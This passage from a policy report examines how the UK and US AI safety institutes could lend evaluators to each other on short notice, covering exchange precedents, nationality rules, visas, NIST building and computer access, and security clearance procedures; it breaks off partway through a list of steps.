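The US government already regularly lends and hosts officials in fields with information at least as sensitive as that in AI testing. The largest arrangements are military. The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration reports in *Foreign National Visits and Assignments Program* that defence organisations and cleared contractors host thousands of official foreign visitors a year, including hundreds of foreign government representatives on assignment.

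Defence exchanges have their legal basis in section 311 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the Secretary of Defense make exchange agreements with friendly governments for both military and civilian staff. An agreement can be one-way, but if it is reciprocal, each side must send people with essentially equal qualifications, training and skills. Each government pays its own people's salaries, travel and living costs, while the host may pay for the use of its facilities, any familiarisation training and any trips it orders. Exchange staff may not swear allegiance to the host country or hold an official capacity in its government, whereas the 1948 civilian law lets a specialist accept an office in a foreign government.

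The defence researchers whom the Engineer and Scientist Exchange Program places in allied laboratories are the closest match to AI evaluators. The U.S. Air Force's *Engineer and Scientist Exchange Program* lists agreements with 16 countries, including the United Kingdom. The programme's budget allows the Air Force to choose about six of its own people a year for two-year tours, which it can extend by one year. The scheme is reciprocal, but the Air Force does not require a one-for-one swap, and that flexibility would suit CAISI.

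Foreign scientists in the programme may stay for less time. Wetsig, in *Engineer and Scientist Exchange Program promotes international cooperation*, describes a British graduate scientist, Leon Plouviez, who spent six months at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio and afterwards continued to work on a technical paper with his American sponsor. The U.S. Army's *DEVCOM hosts German scientist for 'once in a lifetime opportunity'* reports that the German scientist's year-long posting to a military research institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in January 2022.

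We found no figure for the time between nomination and arrival, but the procedure for outgoing Air Force staff must take months. The Air Force invites applications once a year. A panel in Washington selects the candidates and assigns each one a country. Officials then negotiate a position with that country's defence ministry, and the candidate and their supervisor review the job description. Arrangements for moving abroad begin only after everyone has accepted it. Anyone who needs a new language may then spend about six months learning it. An AISI–CAISI loan would avoid the language course, but officials would still have to match a person to a job.

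The home organisation keeps paying a civilian's salary during the exchange and gets no replacement. The Air Force can manage without one engineer for the usual two-year tour, but CAISI is too small to lose someone for that long.

The Department of Defense's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005) requires a legally binding international agreement for nearly all assignments of foreign staff to American defence sites. For exchange staff, the host must also prepare a position description and a disclosure letter setting out the kinds of information the host may share with the visitor's government. The visitor may see only information that the United States has authorised for release to their country, and the department makes no exceptions to its disclosure policy to accommodate an assignment. A contact officer oversees the visitor's requests and meetings.

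Even the Pentagon's mature exchange system treats short-notice arrangements as exceptional. Under a U.S. Army regulation on foreign disclosure, which covers both visits and longer stays, a host command must seek a waiver if it submits a visit request less than 14 calendar days before the start. Fourteen days is the whole period allowed for arranging a short-notice loan.

CAISI cannot join these exchanges under section 311, which covers staff of the Defense Department, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. On the foreign side, the section covers defence and security ministries, but the State Department must concur if a security ministry is not also a defence ministry. AISI could perhaps send an evaluator to a Pentagon laboratory if the Cabinet Office qualified as a security ministry, but the evaluator would not be working for CAISI.

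### The nuclear regulator's assignees

A better model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear power. Like CAISI, it is a civilian technical body, and it handles companies' confidential information. Its predecessor began hosting staff from foreign regulators in 1974. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Foreign Assignee Program* (2016), about 80 people from 21 countries had come since 2005. The NRC hosted 8 to 12 of them a year, for up to three years each.

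Hosting an assignee mainly takes NRC staff time, because each assignee remains an employee of the home regulator. NRC's *Foreign Assignee Program* notes that the home regulator generally chooses the person and pays the salary. Letting the home regulator choose is reasonable when the aim is training and good relations, but it would be less suitable for a short-notice loan between AI institutes, where the host needs a particular skill.

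The NRC's process before arrival has several stages:

1. A foreign regulator, the International Atomic Energy Agency or an NRC commissioner proposes an assignment.
2. An NRC office identifies a suitable project.
3. Security staff check federal databases for information about the candidate.
4. The international office, security staff and the host office write a security plan for that person.
5. These offices and the NRC's lawyers approve the plan, and the agency's executive director sends an invitation to the home employer.
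6. The host office selects a workspace, and the NRC's information technology office provides a computer.

The auditors gave no typical duration for this either. Most steps depend on the one before, so a delay in the database check holds up everything after it. An AI institute could shorten the process by completing the first four steps for several named people in advance.

The computer arrangements would be harder to copy. NRC assignees may not use the agency's internal network, so they have no NRC email address. They get a desktop computer with limited internet access through a guest network, and security staff review any NRC information they want to take home. That may be enough for a nuclear engineer to read documents and write a report, but an AI evaluator would need to run software against a model, often on the host's own systems, and might be able to do very little from a guest connection.

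Those restrictions had also created a risk, because assignees used personal or home-employer accounts for NRC work and some colleagues emailed them documents. The NRC could not see whether sensitive material was passing through those accounts. The auditors also found that, of 17 recent security plans, ten named no alternate supervisor and five did not prohibit the assignee from removing companies' confidential information. At an AI institute, a leak of that kind could expose a developer's unreleased model or a working method for getting past its safeguards. The auditors recommended a written procedure and a secure email system, and NRC managers agreed.

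The NRC has less experience of sending its own people abroad. Galloway (2015) explained in a memo to senior staff, *NRC Employee Temporary Bilateral Assignments to Foreign Regulatory Counterparts*, that the agency had only recently begun to do so routinely. Between 2008 and 2013 some employees went for short periods to France, Finland, China and South Korea. In 2014 the agency chose four people for assignments in Japan and France over the following three years.

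The NRC, the employee and the host signed a memorandum of understanding for each of those loans. Assignments generally lasted no more than a year. The NRC kept the employee on its payroll, paid for travel and lodging, and guaranteed them a job at the same grade and salary on their return. A supervisor at the NRC continued to approve their travel and write their appraisals. These terms would give a CAISI employee considerable reassurance, especially because the institute's leadership has changed so often.

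Galloway's memo cites the Atomic Energy Act as the basis for this cooperation and does not mention section 1451. The Act provides for a programme of international cooperation, research arrangements and agreements with other countries on nuclear technology. CAISI has no founding statute, so it could not rely on an equivalent. The memo also gives a small indication of how slowly such business can move. Its sign-off sheet runs from 10 December 2014 to 20 January 2015, which is 41 days including the Christmas holidays, although the memo only issued general guidance.

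### What the AI institutes could copy

AISI and CAISI could adopt much of what makes these schemes work without action by Congress or Parliament, because it is ordinary administration. The exceptions mostly concern who has authority to approve sending an American official and whether the governments want binding terms.

| Feature | Possible under present law? |
|---|---|
| The home institute keeps paying the salary | Yes. Section 1452 of Title 22 provides for it when an American goes abroad, and NIST's guest programme accepts it for foreigners. |
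| A loan in one direction only | Yes. None of the civilian provisions requires a return loan. |
| A separate written agreement for each person | Yes, on the NRC's model, once the necessary officials have approved the loan. |
| A position description and an information plan before arrival | Yes. The institutes could prepare both for a small pool of named evaluators. |
| A legally binding agreement covering all loans | No. The governments would have to negotiate one, because the 2025 memorandum creates no legal obligations and the 2024 one probably creates none either. |
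| CAISI sending staff under section 1451 on its own authority | No. Congress would have to change the law, because the Secretary of State must authorise the assignment. |
| CAISI using the defence exchanges | No. Congress would have to extend section 311 beyond the Defense Department. |

A binding agreement would be useful but not essential. The defence exchanges need one largely because Pentagon policy requires it, and the NRC managed with individual memoranda. For the AI institutes, an agreement would mainly help by settling costs, liability and the handling of information once rather than for every loan. Negotiating an agreement might take longer than arranging the first few loans case by case, particularly while the wider technology deal remains stalled.

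The State Department's role is the more serious constraint on speed. Section 1451 refers to authorising the assignment of a person, so the Secretary of State could probably approve several named CAISI evaluators for service with AISI before any urgent request arose. Blanket approval for whoever CAISI later chose would be legally riskier, because the national-interest finding and the reimbursement agreement both relate to a particular assignment. Congress could remove the doubt with a short clause letting NIST's director lend technical staff to allied AI institutes. H.R. 9363, the bill that would write CAISI into law, would be an obvious place for it.

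## Nationality rules, visas and entry to the host's buildings

Even if both institutes have the legal power to make a loan, the evaluator's nationality can hold it up, because it affects whether they may hold a post, enter the country, and enter the host's buildings or computer systems. The longest fixed wait is for NIST's buildings. NIST's parent department asks for 30 days' notice before a foreigner starts a stay of 15 days or more. It asks for only one working day's notice for shorter stays, but those visitors may have no clear way to get a computer account.

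### Who may hold a British post

An Act of 1919 still generally bars "aliens", meaning people who are not British, Irish or Commonwealth citizens, from the British civil service. The Civil Service nationality rules open most posts to British and Irish citizens, to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and to many EU citizens who settled there before Brexit took full effect. Americans are in none of these groups, so AISI could appoint an Australian or Canadian evaluator more easily than an American from CAISI.

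Departments also reserve some posts for UK nationals. These are mostly in intelligence, defence and diplomacy, or involve information that could damage national security if it got out. Some of AISI's work on weapons and hacking might fit that description, but AISI does not appear to have published a list of reserved posts.

The Aliens' Employment Act 1955 allows an exception to the general bar if a minister certifies either that no suitably qualified British candidate is available for a type of work or that a particular foreigner has exceptional qualifications or experience. AISI would normally borrow an American for a skill it lacked, so a loan should meet at least one of these conditions. The certificate adds paperwork, but officials could prepare certificates for a few named CAISI evaluators in advance.

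In practice AISI seems relaxed about nationality. It has said in job adverts that it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality, and has encouraged people who do not meet the standard requirements to apply. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, is American, which is evidence that it means this.

All these rules concern people who hold a civil service post. They would probably apply to an American on a formal civil service secondment, but not to one who worked alongside AISI's team without a British appointment.

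### Who may hold an American post

The main American restriction is Executive Order 11935, which President Ford issued in 1976. It limits the competitive service, which covers most ordinary federal posts, to US citizens and nationals. Agencies may still appoint a non-citizen temporarily when the efficiency of the service requires it in a specific case. Ford issued the order after the Supreme Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that kept non-citizens out of most federal jobs, largely because neither Congress nor the President had clearly required the rule.

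Congress's annual spending laws also bar federal agencies from paying most non-citizens who work in the continental United States, although NIST's scientific and engineering staff have their own exemption.

Neither restriction should affect an evaluator on secondment from AISI. The executive order governs appointments and the spending limit governs federal pay, but the evaluator would hold no federal post and would draw a British salary. CAISI would need to avoid giving the evaluator a formal position in its hierarchy or topping up their salary, because both rules could apply if it did either. An allowance for living expenses is less of a problem, because NIST offers one to some foreign guest researchers.

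### Visas

British citizens can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa, but an AISI evaluator probably could not use this option. The State Department expects foreign officials travelling on government business to get an A visa, however short the trip. The British government would have to send a diplomatic note describing the visit. Applicants do not normally need an interview, but a consular officer might question whether someone who takes daily direction from CAISI is travelling on British government business.

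The J-1 visa for exchange visitors fits a secondment better. NIST can sponsor it and helps accepted researchers apply. NIST and the State Department decide together which visa is suitable, depending on the visit's purpose, its length and who pays. The applicant then usually needs an interview at the American embassy in London. Waiting times for interviews change from week to week, so the institutes could not count on getting a J-1 visa within 14 days.

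Until 15 September 2026, J visa holders could stay for as long as their programme lasted. According to McKenzie and Taylor (2026), in *FYI science policy news*, the government now admits them for a fixed period that matches the length of the programme, up to four years. A six-month loan is well within that limit, but the change would matter if CAISI wanted to keep the evaluator longer than planned. Students who need more time must now apply to the immigration service for an extension or leave and get a new visa, and exchange visitors presumably face the same choice. A generous end date on the original paperwork would be sensible.

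CAISI should avoid the H-1B visa. It is for skilled employees, and a person on secondment would not be NIST's employee. Employers also now face a $100,000 fee connected with the visa (Boulder Reporting Lab, *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears*, 2026).

Short visits in the other direction are easier. An American can normally visit the UK for up to six months with an electronic travel authorisation, which usually takes no more than three working days to get. Visitors may attend meetings and share their knowledge but may not fill a role in a British organisation. A CAISI evaluator could therefore spend three days discussing test methods with AISI. If they joined an AISI team for six weeks and took instructions from its leader, they would probably need a work visa.

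The closest match is the Government Authorised Exchange visa, which covers approved schemes for research, training and work experience. The host or another approved body must first sponsor the applicant. The Home Office usually decides work visa applications from abroad within three weeks, which is longer than the 14 days for a short-notice loan. Applicants in many countries can pay for a faster decision, so the 14 days could be met if the sponsorship were already in place.

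### Visitors and guests at NIST

The Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management Program* (Order 207-12, 2021) sets the rules for access to NIST's buildings and computer systems. It divides foreign nationals into two categories by how many calendar days of access they have within twelve months.

| | Foreign national visitor | Foreign national guest |
|---|---|---|
| Days in twelve months | 14 or fewer | 15 or more |
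| Minimum notice | One full business day | 30 calendar days |
| Checks before entry | Registration of personal and passport details | Registration, fingerprints, and security and immigration checks |
| Movement in the building | Continuous escort or observation, except in open areas | Continuous escort or observation, unless the guest has a federal identity card |

The Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management*, a shorter guide for staff, gives the notice period for visitors as 24 hours. If CAISI asked on Friday afternoon for someone to start on Monday morning, it would meet the 24-hour requirement but arguably not the one in the order.

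#### How the days add up

The department adds together a person's days in the building, time spent taking part in a "Department Activity", and access to a non-public computer system, including from abroad. A Department Activity is any discussion, work or event that concerns the department's programmes and is not for public release.

An AISI cyber specialist who arrives at NIST on a Monday and leaves on the Friday of the following week is there for 12 calendar days, because weekends count. If the specialist then logs in from London on three more days to finish the analysis, the total is 15 and they should have been classed as a guest.

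It may be even easier to exceed the limit than this example suggests. The Department of Commerce measures computer access from its start date to its end date. On a strict reading, an account left open for a month would count as a month of access, even if the specialist logged in only twice. CAISI would be wise to close a visitor's account on the day they leave.

The twelve-month period also makes it harder to repeat a short loan. Two 12-day visits in the same year total 24 days, so the second would need the full guest procedure. Like the British rule on repeat secondments, the limit is hardest on a specialist who comes for a week or two whenever a company has a new model.

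#### Work that does not count

Work done in Britain may not count as a Department Activity. The order's definition excludes work that a foreign body does in its own country under a memorandum of understanding, or a similar agreement, with part of the Commerce Department. Gina Raimondo signed the 2024 memorandum as Commerce Secretary, so the exclusion should cover AISI's share of a joint test in London.

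This seems to be one of the memorandum's few practical legal effects. AISI staff could prepare test questions, run software on a public model and analyse results at home without using any of their 14 days. It would also help explain why the institutes have preferred to work from separate offices.

The exclusion applies only to the definition of an activity, and computer access is counted separately, so an AISI evaluator who logged in to a private NIST system from London would probably still use up days. To avoid this, the institutes would have to exchange files and results through a system that the Commerce Department does not own.

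#### What a guest has to go through

For a stay of 15 days or more, CAISI and the evaluator would have to complete these steps:

1. A CAISI employee who is a US citizen agrees to be the sponsor. They must have completed a security course before submitting the request, and must repeat it every year. A sponsor may have no more than five guests without special approval.
2. The sponsor submits two request forms and signs a certificate accepting responsibility for the guest. The sponsor's supervisor endorses it.
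3. A senior NIST official considers whether the visit would bring a tangible benefit and is compatible with protecting sensitive information.
4. Staff check the person against government lists of restricted people and organisations. The minimum investigation also includes an FBI fingerprint check, a search of the terrorist watch list, an immigration check and a check by the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency.
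5. The security office that serves NIST weighs the results and approves or refuses access.
6. Within three days of arrival, the guest meets the security office and signs a statement of conditions.

The 30 days are a minimum notice period, and a decision may take longer. Approval comes only after the investigation is complete, and the order sets no deadline for that. The process could be delayed if nobody had collected a British evaluator's fingerprints and documents in advance.

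Bringing an evaluator in as a visitor while their guest request is pending would not cover the whole wait. If CAISI submitted both requests on Monday 1 March, the evaluator could visit from 3 to 16 March, but guest access could begin on 31 March at the earliest, leaving a two-week gap. The security office might not allow even the initial visit, because the guest rules take effect once the mission requires a visitor to stay beyond 14 days. If CAISI already knew on 1 March that the evaluator would need to stay longer, the office could reasonably treat them as a guest from the start.

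#### What they could do once inside

A visitor can get into the building quickly but may not be able to test a model there. Under the order, NIST may let a *guest* use its computer systems if there is a tangible benefit to its mission. The order has no such procedure for visitors, although it counts their computer access towards the 14 days. CAISI would need to ask NIST's security staff whether a visitor could have an account. If they refused, an American colleague would have to type the commands while the visitor advised, which would be slow but might still be useful.

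Visitors and guests need explicit permission to use their own phones or laptops where sensitive information is present, so an evaluator could not count on bringing test software on a personal machine.

The escort rules would take up some of CAISI's staff time. Guests with a federal identity card may move around their own workspace alone during working hours, but the department's standard card for foreign guests is for people with more than 179 days of access. This seems to mean that an evaluator who came for three months would need continuous escort or observation. The escort must be a US citizen who works for the department and has taken the sponsor's training. A colleague at the next desk could presumably do the observing, but CAISI would have to make sure that someone eligible was always there.

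In the Department of Commerce's *Certification of Conditions and Responsibilities for Departmental Sponsors of Foreign National Guests*, the sponsor also agrees to take all reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised access to classified, proprietary or unreleased material, including source code and software. The guest may see only the material needed for the visit.

An evaluator on loan would probably be visiting to work on a company's unreleased, proprietary model. The order allows the sponsor to share such material if the owner authorises it in writing and the government grants any export licence required. A building pass does not replace either approval. The sponsor is personally responsible for the guest and may lose the right to sponsor anyone for breaking the rules or being negligent. A cautious sponsor at CAISI would therefore want the company's written permission before the evaluator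 arrived.

#### Exceptions and urgent requests

Few of the order's exceptions would help an AI evaluator. The exceptions cover foreign staff whom the department employs overseas, port officials who board certain government ships and aircraft, and officials of about ambassador or vice-minister rank who come for policy talks. Anyone who travels with those senior officials is an ordinary visitor or guest. Permanent US residents also fall outside these two categories, although other access rules still apply to them.

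American citizens working for AISI are in a much better position. The order defines a foreign national as someone who is not a citizen or national of the United States, regardless of employer. Davies, for example, would need no visa and would not face the 30-day notice period. NIST would treat him as a domestic associate, its term for an American outsider who works there. He would still go through a standard background check, and the host might reasonably want to consider that he works for a foreign government. But if speed were the priority, AISI should first check whether one of its American employees had the right skills.

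There is no special procedure for emergencies. A bureau head, in NIST's case its director, can ask the department's Director for Security in writing to waive particular requirements, but the order sets no time limit for the reply. Arvind Raman, who was sworn in as NIST's director on 30 June 2026 (NIST, 2026), is also CAISI's acting head, so he could both decide that CAISI needed a loan and sign the waiver request. If the security office refuses access, a senior NIST official can appeal to the Director for Security, who then decides whether the benefits justify the risk.

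Making several AISI evaluators guests in advance would be more dependable. Each could have a year-long agreement and come to Maryland only when CAISI needed them. The request form requires a purpose and arrival and departure dates, so CAISI would have to describe a continuing programme of joint tests. The security office might object to such an open-ended plan, but nothing in the order clearly rules it out.

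### NIST's own research-security review

NIST also conducts its own review of guests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this review in *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (December 2023). According to the report, NIST had worked with an average of about 800 foreign associates a year since 2013, for periods ranging from weeks to years. NIST would therefore have plenty of experience with the basic paperwork for an AISI loan.

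Since January 2020, a research-security team has reviewed every foreign associate before NIST accepts them, and again each year. Applicants disclose their education, outside affiliations and any funding from abroad. The team also looks at the proposed project, its possible military uses and how the sponsor met the applicant. It consults public sources such as Google Scholar and a screening platform that law enforcement and intelligence agencies share. It then rates the risk as low, medium or high.

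An AISI evaluator should do well in such a review. In fiscal years 2020 to 2022, NIST rated only ten applicants as medium or high risk. It meets to discuss each applicant from a country of concern, such as China, but usually reviews others without a meeting, which ought to be quicker. GAO also found that NIST could accept a riskier applicant with precautions, such as a security briefing for the sponsor or a workspace check, or move them to another project.

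NIST's revised guidance, *Safeguarding International Science* (November 2025), adds a matrix for deciding how much risk a collaboration carries. Under the matrix, research or affiliations with universities or military bodies in countries of concern indicate high risk. Britain is not one of those countries, but past work at a Chinese university could still delay a British applicant.

The type of work could cause more difficulty than the person's background. For its review, NIST asks for a description of the research, written like a publication abstract and limited to basic or applied research. A new method for measuring hacking ability would fit that easily, but a confidential assessment of an unreleased model would fit less well, especially because in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI could describe the loan as research into test methods if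 that were accurate.

GAO mainly criticised how NIST vetted Americans. NIST asked domestic associates only about their employment and organisational affiliations and did not give them a research-security review, even though they too could have troubling foreign ties. NIST agreed to strengthen its disclosure requirements for them. An American who works for AISI may therefore face more questions now than in 2023, most obviously about working for a foreign government.

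### The disputed restrictions of 2026

In early 2026 NIST seemed about to make its programme for foreign researchers much more restrictive. Staff began to hear of new limits in January, and James Kushmerick, director of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, discussed them at a staff meeting on 4 February, though NIST had published nothing about them.

Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news organisation in Colorado, where NIST has its second main campus, broke the story on 12 February. Its anonymous sources inside the institute described these changes:

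- Foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two-year agreements, with one possible extension of a year.
- NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would personally approve every agreement.
- Laboratory leaders who wanted to hire a foreign researcher would first have to show that no qualified American was available.
- NIST would review existing researchers in order of the risk it assigned to their countries.

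British staff would be among the last people NIST reviewed. It would review people from high-risk countries such as China and Russia by 31 March, those from medium-risk countries by 30 September, and those from low-risk countries by 31 December. The low-risk group included the G7 countries and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reported a similar order from its own sources and said the limit would apply retroactively, so people who had already been at NIST for three years might have to leave.

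NIST first responded publicly on 17 February. It acknowledged that it was developing new criteria but said it had not finalised them (Boulder Reporting Lab, 2026). It added that it intended the foreign associates programme for "short-term collaborations". Researchers told reporters that the changes were already affecting people and that NIST was revising some agreements.

Two Democratic members of the House science committee wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February to ask whether the policy existed, how NIST had developed it and whether researchers could appeal (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They noted that NIST had not answered questions their staff had sent on 28 January. NIST did not reply by the new deadline of 25 February either. By then, senior managers had told scientists that the decisions were not final, according to a NIST physicist who spoke to Physics Today.

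Burkhardt finally wrote to researchers on 6 March, telling them there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no required limit on how long they could stay. Group leaders told staff that the 31 March deadline no longer applied. But NIST had already shortened some researchers' agreements, and Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that it had not restored the original end dates. Burkhardt also wrote that NIST was still reviewing its security procedures, so the rules could change again.

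Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources. But the accounts from two news organisations agree on the main points, several researchers heard Kushmerick confirm the policy, and NIST admitted that it was drafting new criteria. The most likely explanation is that managers began applying a draft policy, then backed down after protests. The email is good evidence that no formal cap existed on 6 March, but weaker evidence that nobody had ever planned one.

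NIST does not appear to have published final criteria since then. At his confirmation hearing on 5 March, Raman told senators that he knew of the policy only from news reports. He promised to give NIST access to the best talent while protecting research security. The 27 October 2026 version of NIST's guest programme page lists no maximum stay. It is unclear whether the review of British researchers will go ahead by 31 December.

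A three-year cap would have made little difference to an AISI loan, since even a long secondment would probably end within a year. NIST's preference for short collaborations would arguably help. But the requirement for the director's personal approval might have caused trouble, because one busy official could delay every request. In the part of the email that became public, Burkhardt denied that there was a ban or a time limit but did not mention this approval. AISI should ask whether the approval is still required before planning a loan.

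### Entry to AISI

AISI does not appear to have published an equivalent of Order 207-12. No public document sets out how much notice it needs before a foreign official enters its offices, how long they can stay without further checks, or when they may use its computers. Its internal process could be faster than NIST's or just as slow.

After its move to the Cabinet Office, AISI may have to adopt that department's rules on building passes and computer accounts. CAISI would need to get the current rules from AISI before sending anyone.

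## Security clearance across the two countries

Even with a visa and a NIST pass, an AISI evaluator needs a security clearance to see classified information in the United States, and neither government automatically honours the other's clearances. Most AI testing is unclassified, so clearance rules are more likely to stop an evaluator late in a task, when CAISI compares its results with intelligence, than on the first day of testing.

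### British levels

Britain marks its information OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, and the department responsible for a post decides how much vetting the post needs. The table follows the government's guidance *National security vetting*, updated in September 2024, except for the last column, which lists the residence periods departments commonly ask for. Departments can make exceptions to these periods.

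| Level | What it allows | Main checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | OFFICIAL information; exceptionally, supervised access to SECRET with written permission | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work near public figures at risk, at certain sensitive sites, or with material useful to terrorists | The baseline checks, a security questionnaire, all convictions, and the records of the employer and the Security Service (MI5) | 3 years |
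| Security Check | Regular, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | The same, plus credit and financial history | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET, and any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | The same, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees | 10 years |

The other levels build on the baseline standard, which is not formally a clearance. Residence in the UK matters because many of the checks rely on British records. A British credit agency has little information about someone who arrived last year, and British police records may contain nothing about their life abroad.

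UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, carries out the checks above the baseline. Its published targets were to finish 85% of Counter-Terrorist Checks and Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of new Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). It was far short of both targets at the time, and in September 2022 it finished only 15% of Counter-Terrorist Checks and Security Checks within 25 days.

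Ministers say performance has since recovered. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that a recovery programme had ended in April 2024 and that the vetting service was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)). But when an MP asked for the average time at each level, Jarvis gave no figures (Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025)). In April 2026 he said the government does not disclose "granular performance data" (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)), so outsiders do not know how long a case takes. The targets may also have changed since 2023, because officials review them regularly.

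Even a 25-day check is too slow for a loan that has to start within 14 days. But departments could ask for faster treatment of up to 3% of their requests. Separately, in 2022 the vetting service fast-tracked any clearance needed for Britain's response to the war in Ukraine, and an AI emergency could presumably get similar treatment. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office might help, since the same department would then be responsible for both the institute and the vetting service.

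The vetting service only recommends whether to grant clearance, and the department decides. This became a political problem in 2026, when it emerged that the service had advised against Developed Vetting for Peter Mandelson, who became ambassador to Washington, but the Foreign Office had cleared him (Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*). The government had already promised to review the vetting system in the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*. In April, Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, widened the review to cover how officials make all vetting decisions, according to ARY News' *UK's Starmer orders review into security concerns from Mandelson's time in office* (2026).

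The review could make departments more reluctant to overrule advice or let people start early. The Foreign Office apparently has "Fit and Proper Person exemptions" for people who lack the necessary clearance, but in September ministers refused to say how many it had granted or whether guidance existed (UK Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). AISI should not plan a loan around such an exemption.

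### American levels

Public trust is the lowest American level relevant here. It covers posts whose holders could damage the public's trust in government by abusing their position, but could not harm national security. Officials in these posts have passed a background investigation, but they do not hold a clearance and are not allowed to read classified documents.

The US government grants Secret and Top Secret clearances. It classifies information as Secret if its release could cause serious damage to national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. A Secret clearance also covers information at the lower classification of Confidential.

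Some intelligence has extra protection because it could reveal a source or a method of collection. US officials call it sensitive compartmented information. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. An agency must also find the person eligible, approve them for the particular compartment, and brief them on its rules. The nearest British equivalent is codeword material.

The United States has no general minimum period of residence for citizens who need a clearance, although time abroad can slow the investigation. The Department of Commerce's order on foreign access has a three-year residence rule, but it determines which background investigation a foreign guest gets and does not lead to a clearance. A guest who has lived in the United States for at least three of the last five years gets the basic investigation for non-sensitive federal posts instead of the shorter set of checks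 for newcomers.

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting, gives the latest official clearance times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). These times run from the start of the paperwork to the final decision and exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

| Type of case | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 (projected) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
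| Moderate risk, including Secret | 85 days | 82 days | 40 days |
| High risk, including Top Secret | 148 days | 146 days | 75 days |

Both averages have fallen a long way since late 2025, but the backlog at the government's main investigation agency is growing again. It rose from 101,000 cases in the winter quarter to about 121,000 in the spring.

The figures are probably optimistic. In December 2025 GAO questioned the reliability of the government's data on clearance times and found that much of what officials had told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 underestimated the wait. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people who hold clearances, has pointed out that the averages also include a very large number of military recruits. So the averages may be a poor guide to how long a scientist at NIST would wait.

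Many American officials start work before their vetting is finished, on a preliminary decision based on their forms, fingerprints and a few of the most useful checks. In April–June 2026, these decisions took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk cases and 24 days for high-risk ones. About 80% of people in vetting can start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work does not by itself give access to classified material, so a new CAISI employee might spend the first months on unclassified tests.

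An existing clearance transfers quickly within the American system. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, took an average of one day to accept someone already vetted elsewhere, and two days in the latest quarter. The British and American governments publish no comparable figure for accepting people vetted by the other.

### What AISI and CAISI posts require

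AISI can employ people before they have a clearance. Its standard job advert requires the baseline check before appointment and states a "strong preference" for candidates who could get a Counter-Terrorist Check. Adverts for jobs that need a higher clearance specify the level. An evaluator at AISI may have anything from the baseline check to Developed Vetting, so CAISI could not assume that the specialist it wants has a British clearance to certify.

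CAISI does not appear to have published the clearance levels for its posts. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, so much of its work should be possible without a clearance. Some of its staff presumably need one anyway, because CAISI also works with defence and intelligence agencies, whose concerns affect what is worth testing.

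The requirement also depends on what the person will do during the loan. If an AISI cyber specialist with Developed Vetting spends six weeks writing public test tasks at NIST, nobody needs to tell the Americans about the specialist's clearance. But if the specialist will attend even one classified briefing, the British government should start the paperwork before the trip.

### Limited access for foreigners

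Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves ordinary eligibility for classified information for US citizens. Section 2.6 makes a narrow exception. An agency may give a foreign employee limited access if all of these conditions hold:

- The agency has compelling reasons connected with its mission.
- The person has special expertise.
- Access is only for a specific programme, project, contract or similar purpose for which the person needs it.
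- The information is at no higher a level than the United States may release to the person's country of citizenship.
- Investigators can properly check the last ten years of the person's life.

The highest level of US classified information a foreign national can access depends on their nationality. For a British citizen it could be fairly high, since the US shares a great deal of such information with the UK. The separate rules for companies that do classified government work are stricter and cap access at Secret for all foreign nationals. The head of an agency, or the senior official in charge of its clearance programme, may make exceptions to the order's conditions, but only to further substantial national security interests.

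An AISI evaluator on secondment might not count as an employee under the executive order. The order uses the word broadly and includes people "detailed or assigned to" an agency, which could cover a secondee. But the Department of Commerce generally treats foreign guests as ineligible for classified access under the same order. CAISI would have to persuade the department's security office that a guest could also be an employee for this purpose.

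The ten-year check is also difficult because most of the records would be in Britain, and American investigators would need British help to see them. The order sets no deadline. Limited access therefore seems better suited to keeping a rare expert on a long project than to getting help within two weeks.

### Certifying a clearance

Someone who still works for the British government has a more natural route through the general security agreement that the two governments have had since 1961. Under agreements of this kind, each side protects the other's classified information about as well as its own, uses it only for the agreed purpose, and does not pass it to a third country without permission. Each side also relies on the other to vet its own officials.

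A certified clearance differs legally from limited access, in which an American agency decides to trust an individual foreigner. Under a certified clearance, the American government releases information to the British government, and the visiting official receives it on Britain's behalf. The official doesn't acquire an American clearance and cannot use the certificate to join other classified projects.

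NIST does not appear to have published its own procedure for classified visits. The usual sequence between the two governments would be roughly this for an AISI evaluator going to CAISI:

1. CAISI describes the work, the dates, the places and the highest classification the evaluator needs to see. If the clearance is already current, this could take a day.
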